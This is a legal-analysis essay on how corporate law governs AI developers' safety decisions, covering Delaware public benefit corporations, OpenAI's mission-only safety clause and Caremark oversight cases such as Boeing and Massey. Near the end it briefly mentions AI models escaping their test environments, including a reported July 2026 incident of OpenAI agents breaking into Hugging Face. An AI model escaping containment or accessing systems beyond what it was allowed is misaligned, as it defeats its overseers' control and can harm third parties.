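It might mean that directors owe a duty to each person, who has a legal right to its performance. This version specifies who holds the right but not what they can demand. In the medical case, a patient could sue the board for waiting, and a healthy person could sue it for releasing the model. A judge would have to pick one of the rankings in the table to decide either case. Wilberforce thought the residents of one city were too many for a workable trust, and here every person on earth could bring a claim. No court is likely to accept this version, and a developer that uses the language of fiduciary duty should not let people think they have such a right.

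It might instead mean that directors must pursue humanity's benefit as a purpose. Charity law shows that this is possible. A judge can tell whether directors took money for themselves, spent the charity's assets on other purposes or failed to consider a large group of people. *Not for Private Gain* quotes a Delaware rule that a charity's directors have no power to take an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to its goals. But a judge could rarely overrule a board that had honestly considered whether a release benefits humanity on balance. A more specific purpose would be easier to enforce. If directors had to "ensure that no model is released before independent experts have tested it for dangerous biological capabilities", a judge could tell whether they had done it.

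A duty to humanity might instead mean that directors must not impose certain harms on anyone, whatever the benefits. OpenAI's Charter contains a loose version of this in its promise to avoid uses of AGI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Criddle and Fox-Decent's test for states suggests a stricter version, which would forbid actions that nobody could understand as taken on behalf of the people they hurt. The test works well for torture, where the harm is certain and deliberate, but less well for a model release, which creates only a chance of harm. People live with many small risks from others, such as traffic and aircraft overhead, so a useful rule has to specify which harms it covers and how likely a harm must be before the rule forbids the action.

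Suppose a developer's certificate forbade any release that adds more than a 0.01% chance of killing at least a million people. That would rule out the medical release, with its 0.1% chance. The directors could apply this limit without deciding how much future people count or claiming to represent anyone. Since the limit would be in the certificate, investors would know about it when they bought their shares, and directors would not have to weigh it against profit.

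This is the most definite of the three versions, but under it a million patients who might have lived would die. The rule also depends on an estimate that nobody can yet make with much precision, and directors who wanted to release a model could look for experts who would put the risk at 0.009%. It also doesn't cover who should benefit from AI. A developer could respect the limit and sell its treatments only to the rich, so a company that means to benefit all of humanity still needs a purpose as well.

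## The duty to balance, and OpenAI's safety clause

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both PBCs, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance humanity's benefit against other interests. OpenAI Group's safety clause is an exception to that duty.

### What Delaware's statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC to intend to operate "in a responsible and sustainable manner" and to produce a public benefit. That benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The definition is broad enough to cover both humanity's long-term future and a local arts group.

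Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires directors to balance the public benefit named in the company's charter, the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company materially affects. Most constituency statutes only permit directors to consider interests other than the stockholders'. But section 365 doesn't set the weight of each interest, so the board still decides how much strangers' losses count.

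The test for these decisions is easy to pass. A director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if she is informed and disinterested and her decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the directors of a PBC study the release in the earlier example, which would gain stockholders $20 billion and do the world $100 billion of harm on average, and then approve it. A plaintiff could argue that nobody who was really balancing would accept five dollars of harm for each dollar of gain. The directors would answer that the estimates are uncertain and that the board of an ordinary corporation would have approved the same release. They would have a good chance of winning, and a board that refused the release would have an even better chance.

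Directors who fail the test seldom have to pay damages or legal costs themselves. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally under the rules that let companies exempt directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict in these decisions, unless it would in an ordinary corporation.

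A Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, applied the test in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes it as the first written decision on what a PBC's directors owe stockholders when control of the company changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two lenders that owned some of its stock offered a new loan if they could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about a quarter to about 85%. A committee of independent directors accepted, and other stockholders sued because they thought the committee had not searched hard enough for a better offer.

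Cook dismissed the suit. The *Revlon* duty to get the best price could not apply, because it conflicts with the duty to balance. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested, and they criticized only its search for a better price. To show that the committee was uninformed, they also needed to allege that it had failed to learn about the other interests it had to balance.

A PBC's board may therefore sell an AI developer to the lower of two bidders because that bidder has a better safety record, which an ordinary corporation's board could not do in a cash auction. But the same freedom would protect a board that took the higher bid and ignored what the safety record meant for the public, as long as it had informed itself about this first. MPower's directors did not have to prove that they had thought about the students. As Cooley points out, they won because the plaintiffs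 never alleged a failure to balance.

### Humanity's benefit, but nobody's right

Section 365 also provides that the public benefit provisions do not give a director "any duty to any person" on account of that person's interest in the benefit or any interest of theirs that the company's conduct affects. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders.

Humanity is therefore the named beneficiary of Anthropic's public benefit, but no one has a legal right to that benefit. The farmer in Kenya from the medical example could not sue the directors for failing to balance her interests against the stockholders'. Only stockholders with large enough holdings can bring that claim, and they may lose money when directors pursue the public benefit.

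A charity's beneficiaries have no personal right either, but an attorney general can act for them. The PBC statute gives no official that job. Section 366 instead requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years. The report must give the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

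The board chooses the objectives and the standards, and then assesses itself. A developer could count the safety papers it has published instead of the times its models escaped from a test environment. It must publish the report, or have an outside body certify its performance, only if its certificate or bylaws require it, though a report that goes to every stockholder of a listed company is unlikely to stay private. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of the clothing company Patagonia, one of the best-regarded PBCs, told Latsonas that the form leaves boards considerable leeway in how they "self-report to shareholders" and can lead to greenwashing.

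### OpenAI's exception, phrase by phrase

The duty to balance, as described on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has no exception for safety. According to the filing, even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals". Anthropic's directors may therefore give weight to what a delay would cost investors when they decide whether to release a model. However, Anthropic's stated benefit does refer to the "responsible" development of AI, so the directors would find it hard to present careless development as a way of promoting that benefit.

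Under OpenAI Group's October 2025 certificate, by contrast, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter (2026) quote the clause at length in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

The safety clause begins by stating that it applies "having considered the appropriate balance" of several factors. These words are probably there because Delaware's statute requires a PBC's board to balance, and a certificate that simply required directors to ignore stockholders might conflict with it. The most sensible reading is that OpenAI did the balancing in advance and decided that directors should consider only the mission on safety issues. Otherwise, directors would have to weigh stockholders' interests in each case before applying a rule that forbids them to consider those interests. A stockholder who lost money on a canceled release could still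 argue that the statute requires the board to balance every time.

Under the next part of the clause, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". "Any other interest" covers the interests of employees, customers and people whom a model might injure. Directors may weigh an injured person's losses only because benefiting humanity includes benefiting her. The clause restricts what directors may consider rather than what they may decide. A director would breach it by voting for an early release to support the share price, but not by casting the same vote because she thought it best for humanity.

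The clause's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, the term includes every action and decision of the Safety and Security Committee's members in that role, and the for-profit board's decisions on such matters. This definition doesn't help much with issues the committee has not taken up. For example, a decision to lobby against mandatory testing could be classed as a safety issue or as government relations. It is also unclear whether the term covers a contract with the Pentagon or the share of computing power that safety researchers get. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to involve safety issues, which would give the clause a wide reach. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted the term by September 2026.

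The for-profit company's board will usually be the first to decide whether an issue falls under the clause. If directors may consider stockholders' financial interests when making that decision, they can avoid the clause by calling a safety question a commercial one. A judge should treat this classification as part of the safety decision, so that directors may consider only the mission when making it, but the memorandum does not address this. The clause also applies only to the board, while employees make most decisions about how to test and monitor a model. It will not affect those decisions unless managers follow the same rule or bring the issue to the directors.

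The last part protects directors, who satisfy their fiduciary duties by complying with the mission-only rule. Neither they nor the company's officers have "any liability whatsoever" for complying or helping others to comply. A director who votes to withhold a model worth $20 billion to stockholders does not need the business case that an ordinary corporation's board would. The protection also goes further than the normal PBC rule, which would still require her to balance stockholders' losses against other interests.

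But the protection also covers a director who approves a dangerous release, provided she considered only the mission. Read literally, it might even cover one who never looked at the test results. A judge could avoid that outcome by holding that nobody can "consider" what a release means for humanity without adequate information about its dangers. The drafters could have removed the doubt by adding the word "informed", which the statute's test includes.

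### Why a mission-only board might choose speed

On safety issues, the clause requires directors to consider the mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It does not require them to put safety first. The certificate mentions safe development in a separate sentence about efforts that the company "may also" support.

Earlier wording was less permissive. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for one of the entities in its old structure, described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". A director could not have fulfilled that mission with an unsafe system, however useful it was. Fortune (2026) reports that the mission statement changed six times across nine of OpenAI's tax filings, and that the last change removed "safely".

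A board could decide in good faith that a faster release serves the present mission. In the medical example, directors who counted only people now alive would release the model a year early. Directors might also think that a less careful competitor will reach AGI first if OpenAI slows down. This argument is hard to disprove, and every developer in a race can make it at the same time.

The clause excludes stockholders' financial interests, but a director could still argue that the company needs the revenue to pay for research that the mission requires. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake makes it even harder to separate financial interests from the mission. A release that added $20 billion to the company's value would add about $5.2 billion to the Foundation's holding, which the Foundation could spend on curing diseases. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, the wording seems to forbid the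 board to consider that gain, but a director might reply that she is considering the cures it could fund.

The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias the Foundation's safety committee toward speed. The concern is reasonable even if no director gains personally, because a director who wants more money for charity also has a reason to favor speed.

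A clause that put safety first would have to rank it above the mission's other parts. Before the restructuring, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, urged OpenAI to explain in more detail in its certificate what makes AGI safe and what it means for everyone to benefit, but the mission is still one general sentence. The clause therefore mainly makes caution lawful when it is expensive, and compels it only if the directors already believe that caution is best for humanity.

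### How the attorneys general got the clause

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, did not include this rule. It would have turned the for-profit arm into a PBC in which the nonprofit was a large stockholder without control. The nonprofit would have run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter think the plan was at least partly a response to the investor SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a conventional company without a cap on profits. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, but it gave few details.

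The mission-only rule was then among the conditions on which Delaware and California agreed not to object. Delaware News (2025) lists it as one of the commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, secured, and the California memorandum contains the same rule. Disputes about the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

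The clause is in Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate, which covers its public benefit, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend any part of that article. The narrower duty to give California 21 days' notice covers changes to the mission and to the Foundation's special voting rights, but does not expressly cover a change to the safety clause that leaves the mission sentence alone. Deleting the clause would break OpenAI's promise to have one, but weakening its wording might be harder to challenge.

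The attorneys general also preserved the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract between the Foundation and the for-profit company must give it "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the for-profit board but can attend all board meetings and receives the information that directors get. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the arrangement gives the committee a "pretty active role".

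These powers are stronger than the safety clause in one respect, because the committee can stop a release that the for-profit's directors want, while the clause depends on those directors' own view of what the mission requires. Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that there had been no pushback when it used its authority. But the Foundation's board could narrow that authority in future, since the memorandum requires only that it give California advance notice of material changes. The September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers is not public.

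The committee also has to know enough to use its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the for-profit company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body whose committee can stop any model's release, but Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so the remark does not prove that the Foundation neglects oversight.

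### What the critics won

Not For Private Gain (2025) had objected to the May plan because it did not guarantee that the mission would come before profit. A PBC's directors would only have to balance the two, the nonprofit would have less control, and the attorneys general could not use the nonprofit to enforce powers it had lost. The group wanted the certificate to put the mission and the OpenAI Charter above all other interests, and wanted either the nonprofit or an independent body to have enough power to enforce this.

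The group anticipated that OpenAI could reply that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors. Directors have the same duty to balance whether a nonprofit or investors appoint them. The nonprofit could fire directors who decided that the balance favored profit, but their replacements would have the same duty, face the same facts, and might make the same decision. This argument is sound but has limited force, because the statutory test is so lenient that the replacements could almost always lawfully choose the mission. The more serious weakness of the May plan was that nothing would have required them to choose it.

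| What the critics wanted | Final terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Yes on safety and security; elsewhere directors balance | Partly met |
| The nonprofit controls the business | It appoints directors, can remove them and can block safety decisions, but no longer manages the company | Partly met |
| The attorneys general can enforce the mission | They oversee the Foundation's use of its powers and OpenAI's compliance with the agreements | Partly met |
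| Most directors are independent | Yes, but the for-profit board judges who is independent | Met on paper |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | It must use the Charter's principles, but the promise is not in the certificate | Partly met |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No such right | Not met |
| Investors' profits have a cap | No cap; the Foundation has a 26% stake and a warrant | Not met |

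The first row matters most for directors' duties. Under the 2023 agreement, the mission came before profit in all matters, and investors accepted that the company might never make a profit. The new certificate preserves this priority only for safety and security. The critics called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but regretted that the priority did not explicitly cover lobbying. Their regret is justified, because a developer could do more harm by weakening the rules for its whole industry than by releasing one model too early.

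The agreements did improve on Delaware's reporting rule, which requires only a report to stockholders every two years. OpenAI Group must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission. Its senior managers must also be available to meet California's attorney general each quarter. OpenAI had not published its first report by September 2026, but the deadline was late October.

### How long PBC status lasts

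When Delaware created the PBC in 2013, a company needed more than an ordinary majority of its stockholders' votes to become a PBC or stop being one. Stockholders who objected to the change had appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court. According to Cooley, amendments in 2020 removed both the higher voting threshold and the appraisal rights. A board and an ordinary majority can now end the duty to balance, unless the company's own documents make it harder.

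At OpenAI, the Foundation can block changes to the public benefit article. It keeps that veto only while it holds its special Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. At Anthropic, a company that the founders own will have 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters once the shares are listed. Under Delaware's default rule, the founders' votes would then decide whether a board proposal to end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation passes.

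xAI had no comparable protection when it ended its Nevada benefit status in May 2024. It had held that status only since April 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its stated purpose was "to create a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that Nevada law also required a yearly assessment of that impact and a published report.

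MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted that Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission when xAI made the change. xAI filed the change with Nevada's secretary of state but did not announce it, and CNBC reported it only in August 2025, 15 months after the company's duty to society had ended.

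## How courts review a vague duty

Even while xAI's directors had a duty to society, a judge would probably have upheld any release decision they made honestly and on good information. Judges decide most cases against directors by a standard of review, which is more lenient than the standard of conduct that directors are supposed to meet. In most of the law the two standards are the same. Drivers, for example, must take reasonable care, and after an accident a jury decides whether they did. Directors should also take reasonable care, but a judge will usually intervene only if their process was far worse than unreasonable.

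Directors' standards of conduct differ greatly among the leading developers, but the standards of review differ much less. Alphabet's directors must serve its shareholders, Anthropic's must balance several interests, and, on safety issues, OpenAI Group's must consider only the mission. A judge reviewing any of these boards' decisions to release a model would ask whether the directors were disinterested, informed and acting in good faith. The answers decide most cases, so directors with different duties can win with the same defense.

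### One release decision, test by test

Suppose the nine-member board of an ordinary Delaware corporation approves the release described earlier, of a model that would earn shareholders $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing catastrophic harm. A lesser accident follows, which costs the company $50 billion in fines, settlements and lost customers. Shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf.

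If the directors studied the safety tests, had no personal stake and honestly believed the release would benefit the company, the business judgment rule protects them. The judge will normally dismiss the case before the shareholders can question anyone under oath. The accident itself does not prove a breach of duty, because the judge looks at what the directors knew and did beforehand. The shareholders could still win by showing that the decision was irrational, but the directors can easily defend pursuing a $20 billion gain against an expected loss of $9 billion to shareholders.

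The rule would equally protect a board that refused the release or dismissed a chief executive who insisted on it. In April 2026 Laster applied the rule to uphold a family supermarket company's dismissal of its chief executive, according to Akin's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under The Business Judgment Rule* (2026).

Judges defer to boards because judges are not business experts, and because a bad outcome looks more predictable afterward than it did at the time. They also want directors to take risks, since an investor with shares in many companies can absorb a few failures and does better if boards are bold. But this last reason depends on the losses falling on investors who chose the risk. It is a poor argument for deference when most of the possible harm would fall on strangers, yet the rule makes no exception for such cases.

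The directors lose this protection if a majority of them have a conflict of interest. Suppose five of the nine own large stakes in a robotics company that needs the model by spring. The judge would then apply entire fairness review, the strictest test in Delaware corporate law, and the directors would have to prove fair dealing and a fair price. Fair dealing covers how the decision was made, including who chose the release date and what the other directors knew. To prove a fair price, the directors would have to show that the robotics company paid as much as an unrelated customer would have. Since 2025, a Delaware statute has let boards avoid this test by leaving such a deal to a committee of informed, disinterested directors.

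Under the entire fairness test, courts examine whether a transaction was fair to the company and its shareholders. Directors who charged the robotics company the full market price could pass this test, however unfair the release was to the people it endangered.

A board can also lose the rule's protection by deciding with far too little information. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of the railcar leasing company Trans Union approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had not read the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although the price was well above the market price. Directors who approved an AI release without asking for the test results would be in a similar position. Merely asking too few questions is not gross negligence, however. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co.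 Derivative Litigation*, quotes a definition of gross negligence in corporate law as "conduct akin to recklessness".

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its corporation law. The section lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, which is called exculpation. Most large companies have such a provision. Under it, the directors who never asked for the test results would have breached their duty but would owe no damages. Exculpation does not cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal profit, and a judge can still block a decision in advance. Since 2022 companies have also been able to exempt senior officers, but not from suits brought on the company's behalf.

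To win damages from directors who have no conflict of interest, shareholders therefore have to prove bad faith. Directors act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue something other than the company's good, break the law or ignore a duty they know they have. If the minutes of OpenAI Group's board showed that directors had approved a dangerous model to support the share price, this would be strong evidence that they had knowingly broken the safety clause. But few directors would record such a motive. Henry Ford and craigslist's directors were unusually open about theirs, and any competent lawyer would now advise against that.

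### The oversight duty, from Caremark to McDonald's

These tests apply when the board has made a decision. Often the directors never discussed the risk that led to the disaster, and shareholders then rely on the oversight duty.

The duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million after the government accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have caught this. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing legal problems to their attention, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable. He called oversight liability "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Caremark's board had an internal audit plan and had relied on lawyers' advice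 that the company's contracts with doctors were legal, so Allen thought the claims were weak. He approved a settlement that gave the company some new compliance procedures but no money.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) involved the bank AmSouth, which paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees had failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running a fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court said that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth's directors had done neither. The bank had a compliance department that reported to the board, and Mayer Brown (2019) notes that there were no red flags to alert the directors. The shareholders lost, but the court held that an oversight failure is a form of bad faith and therefore disloyal, so exculpation does not cover it.

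For years afterward, shareholders rarely got past the first stage of these cases. That began to change with a case about Blue Bell, a company that made little besides ice cream. According to *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019), listeria in Blue Bell's products sickened many consumers and killed three, and the company had to recall everything it sold. Tests had found listeria in its plants for years, but management did not tell the board. The board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it.

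Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food regulations and that managers kept them informed about operations in general. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not a board-level system for monitoring food safety, which it called "mission critical" for a company whose only product was ice cream. The court let the case go ahead, and the case later settled for $60 million.

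Boeing's directors were in a similar position when two 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) described a board with five standing committees, none of which had the specific task of overseeing airplane safety or a charter that mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk in general but never asked for a presentation on the safety of the 737 MAX. A former director had remarked that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

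Zurn let the shareholders pursue the directors on both grounds in *Stone*. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash, and that it ignored red flags between the first and second crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing. Boeing also had to create a board committee for aerospace safety and ensure that at least three directors had relevant expertise.

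The settlement is one of the largest of its kind, but it was smaller than the $243.6 million criminal penalty that Boeing paid over the same airplane. Zurn called the passengers and their families the primary victims, but explained that corporate law recognizes another set, Boeing and its stockholders, who had lost billions of dollars. The case was about those financial losses. An AI accident that killed many people without costing the developer anything would give shareholders no damages to claim under the oversight duty.

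*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers, like directors, must look for and respond to red flags, mainly within their own areas of responsibility, and refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst. Five weeks later he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem once they knew about it.

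The extension covers some people whom OpenAI's safety clause leaves out. A chief scientist who knowingly kept alarming test results from the directors could breach the oversight duty even if the directors had done nothing wrong. But such a claim can be harder to bring to court. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers in 2021 because the shareholders had not shown that the board could not pursue those claims itself.

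### Boeing's second case

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets, and they did not put the bolts back or record the removal. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case.

Boeing's board had changed since the crashes. It discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Significant incidents were to be reported to the board or the committee within 24 hours if possible. The shareholders used these records against the directors, filling 95 pages of their complaint with warnings about inexperienced workers, defective parts, loose debris and false certifications that work had been done. Zurn agreed with the defendants that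 "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and thought that using the records this way would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), shareholders must now show that directors consciously ignored a red flag that clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the company and was closely related to the harm that followed. Zurn called most of the warnings yellow flags because they concerned general risks that management was already trying to reduce. Some of the warnings were unrelated to the missing bolts.

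The decision is fair to the directors. Boeing had repeatedly delayed production increases when there were problems, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to put profit before safety. But the decision shows how little the duty depends on results. In 2023, the board's audit committee received a report that false certifications had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to reduce them had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn did not think this required the board to act, since management was investigating the causes and training employees. After the accident, regulators identified 97 alleged violations at Boeing and its supplier. A board that receives reports on a persistent safety problem and sees managers working on it is much safer in court than one that never hears about the problem.

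*Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, 2026) recommends clear committee responsibilities and detailed records of how the board followed up on problems. The writers' law firm represented Boeing and the directors. Keeping such records can improve safety by forcing directors to ask what happened to a problem they heard about six months earlier, but directors can also end up documenting the problem instead of solving it.

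The two Boeing cases and the decisions before them show that judges are willing to check whether a safety committee met, whether directors responded to a warning and whether they knew the company was breaking the law. None of the cases required a judge to decide how much profit a company should have given up for safety. In *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, even shareholder primacy was enough to support a claim, because customer deaths also harm the business.

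### Breaking the law for profit

The coal company Massey Energy had a board safety committee but still failed to satisfy a judge. An explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners in April 2010. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011) describes a chief executive, Don Blankenship, who thought he knew more about mine safety than the regulators. In a 2005 memo, Blankenship told mine superintendents to ignore requests for any work other than to "run coal", such as building overcasts, which help ventilate a mine. Days later he wrote again that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety.

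In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a fire that had killed two miners. It set up the safety committee the same year to settle a shareholder suit, but its safety violations kept increasing. The directors pointed to measures on which Massey was about average for the industry. Strine thought the evidence supported a plausible inference that they had only gone "through the motions".

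Strine was then a judge on the Court of Chancery, and the shareholders had asked him to block Massey's sale to a competitor. He refused, but said their oversight claims were strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," he wrote. He reasoned that Delaware allows corporations to pursue only lawful business by lawful acts, so directors who knowingly break the law are disloyal no matter how profitable the result.

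Breaking the law is one of the few things a judge will not excuse for a business reason, but a suit for damages may still recover little. If a board earned shareholders $20 billion by skipping a legally required test, and the only harm was a $1 million fine, the company would be far richer.

Strine also doubted that the claims against Massey's directors were worth much. The shareholders would have to prove what each director knew, insurance might not pay for deliberate wrongdoing, and even wealthy directors could repay only a small part of the company's losses. In the example, a payment as large as Boeing's would cover less than 0.5% of the developer's $50 billion loss. According to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017), the court dismissed the Massey claims because the shareholders had lost the right to bring them when the sale closed.

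Claims about business risk have mostly failed where the company has broken no law. Citigroup's shareholders sued over its losses on risky mortgages, arguing that the directors had missed clear warnings. In 2009 Chandler dismissed the oversight claims, reasoning that a judge can hardly ever tell in hindsight whether a board weighed a risk properly. SolarWinds, a software company, lost much of its market value after hackers hid malicious code in a product that thousands of organizations used. A Delaware judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in 2022, noting that no case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case that might justify it.

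The SolarWinds decision is a serious obstacle to legal claims over AI safety. Many of the worst dangers involve outsiders who steal a model or misuse it, and how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business decision unless the law sets a requirement. A claim that a developer broke its own published safety policy faces much the same obstacle. The breach may be good evidence that managers were careless, but the policy is not law unless a statute makes it binding.

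The case law leaves some room, however, for claims where no law was broken. Zurn quotes one decision that limits red flags to obvious violations of law and another that also includes signs that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Under the broader wording, shareholders could argue that directors who ignored specific evidence of an approaching disaster acted in bad faith, even if no statute covered it. That would be the better rule for AI, because a developer's own researchers may find a new danger before legislators anticipate it.

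### What oversight of AI safety would involve

A judge applying these cases would first ask whether AI safety is mission-critical for the company. It probably is at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they sell little except AI, as Blue Bell sold little except ice cream, and a catastrophe could destroy either company. Anthropic's stated public benefit, which refers to "responsible" development, also supports this conclusion. Alphabet has many other businesses, but safety can be mission-critical at a company with several products, as it was at Boeing, where commercial airplanes brought in 45% of revenue in 2019.

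Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations. AI developers have had far fewer, although new AI safety statutes are narrowing the difference. Without such rules, a judge might decide that a dangerous but legal model was a business risk rather than a legal one. Directors need a reporting system for mission-critical risks, but not every mission-critical risk is a legal risk.

Under a credible monitoring system, a particular board committee would be responsible for catastrophic risks and would discuss them regularly. Managers would have to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and safety researchers could reach directors without going through the executives who want to launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has some of these features, but it belongs to the Foundation. The for-profit company's directors have their own oversight duty, so they would still need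 their own reports and should not assume that the committee will catch everything.

*How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) points out that AI systems are harder to monitor because nobody may understand why they behave as they do. A missing bolt on an airplane is easier to recognize as a defect. The oversight duty requires a good-faith effort, so directors would not be liable just because their researchers could not explain a model. But they could not use that difficulty as a reason to have no reporting at all.

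Directors also have to monitor whether managers report test results honestly. In *In re Clovis Oncology* (2019), shareholders alleged that a drug company's board ignored signs that managers were exaggerating a cancer drug's results by counting responses that the trial's rules excluded. The judge let the claim proceed. An AI developer's board would risk a similar claim if it knew that managers were leaving failed safety tests out of reports that the law required to be accurate.

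The table applies the reasoning in Boeing's second case to invented reports that directors might receive. No judge has yet ruled on anything like them.

| What the board learns | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Users bypass the model's safeguards more often than the company's target allows, and engineers are working on it | Yellow flag | A general risk that management is addressing |
| Many safety researchers have left and managers are struggling to replace them | Yellow flag | Staffing is normally a business risk |
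| A model has repeatedly escaped its test environment, and nobody is working on a fix | Possibly a red flag | A specific warning of serious harm, but perhaps no illegality |
| The company's lawyers say that the planned release would break a testing law | Red flag | Directors may not knowingly break the law |
| A model gives accurate advice on making a virus, and a year later another model causes a stock market crash | Not a red flag for the crash | The warning has too little to do with the harm |

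The third report would be the hardest for a judge to classify. If the board asked for a plan, set a deadline and then decided that the model was safe enough to release, its decision would probably stand even if it proved disastrous. If the directors read the report and moved on to the next item, shareholders would have a much better case. A similar earlier accident would strengthen their case. OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's directors could hardly call another escape unforeseeable.

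A PBC's directors may face a greater risk of liability from the oversight duty than from the duty to balance. The PBC statute's special protection for directors who fail to balance does not expressly extend to those who consciously ignore a red flag. The owners of a PBC may therefore be more likely to recover money if directors ignored a test report than if they gave humanity's interests too little weight.

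### Oversight lawsuits about AI so far

No court appears to have decided an oversight claim about AI safety, and Bongiorno and colleagues reported in May 2026 that no Delaware court had ruled on any oversight claim based on AI risk. The nearest earlier decision concerned a telecommunications company whose parent allegedly wanted to centralize customer data to train AI. According to Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024), the judge dismissed the case because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue first was pointless.

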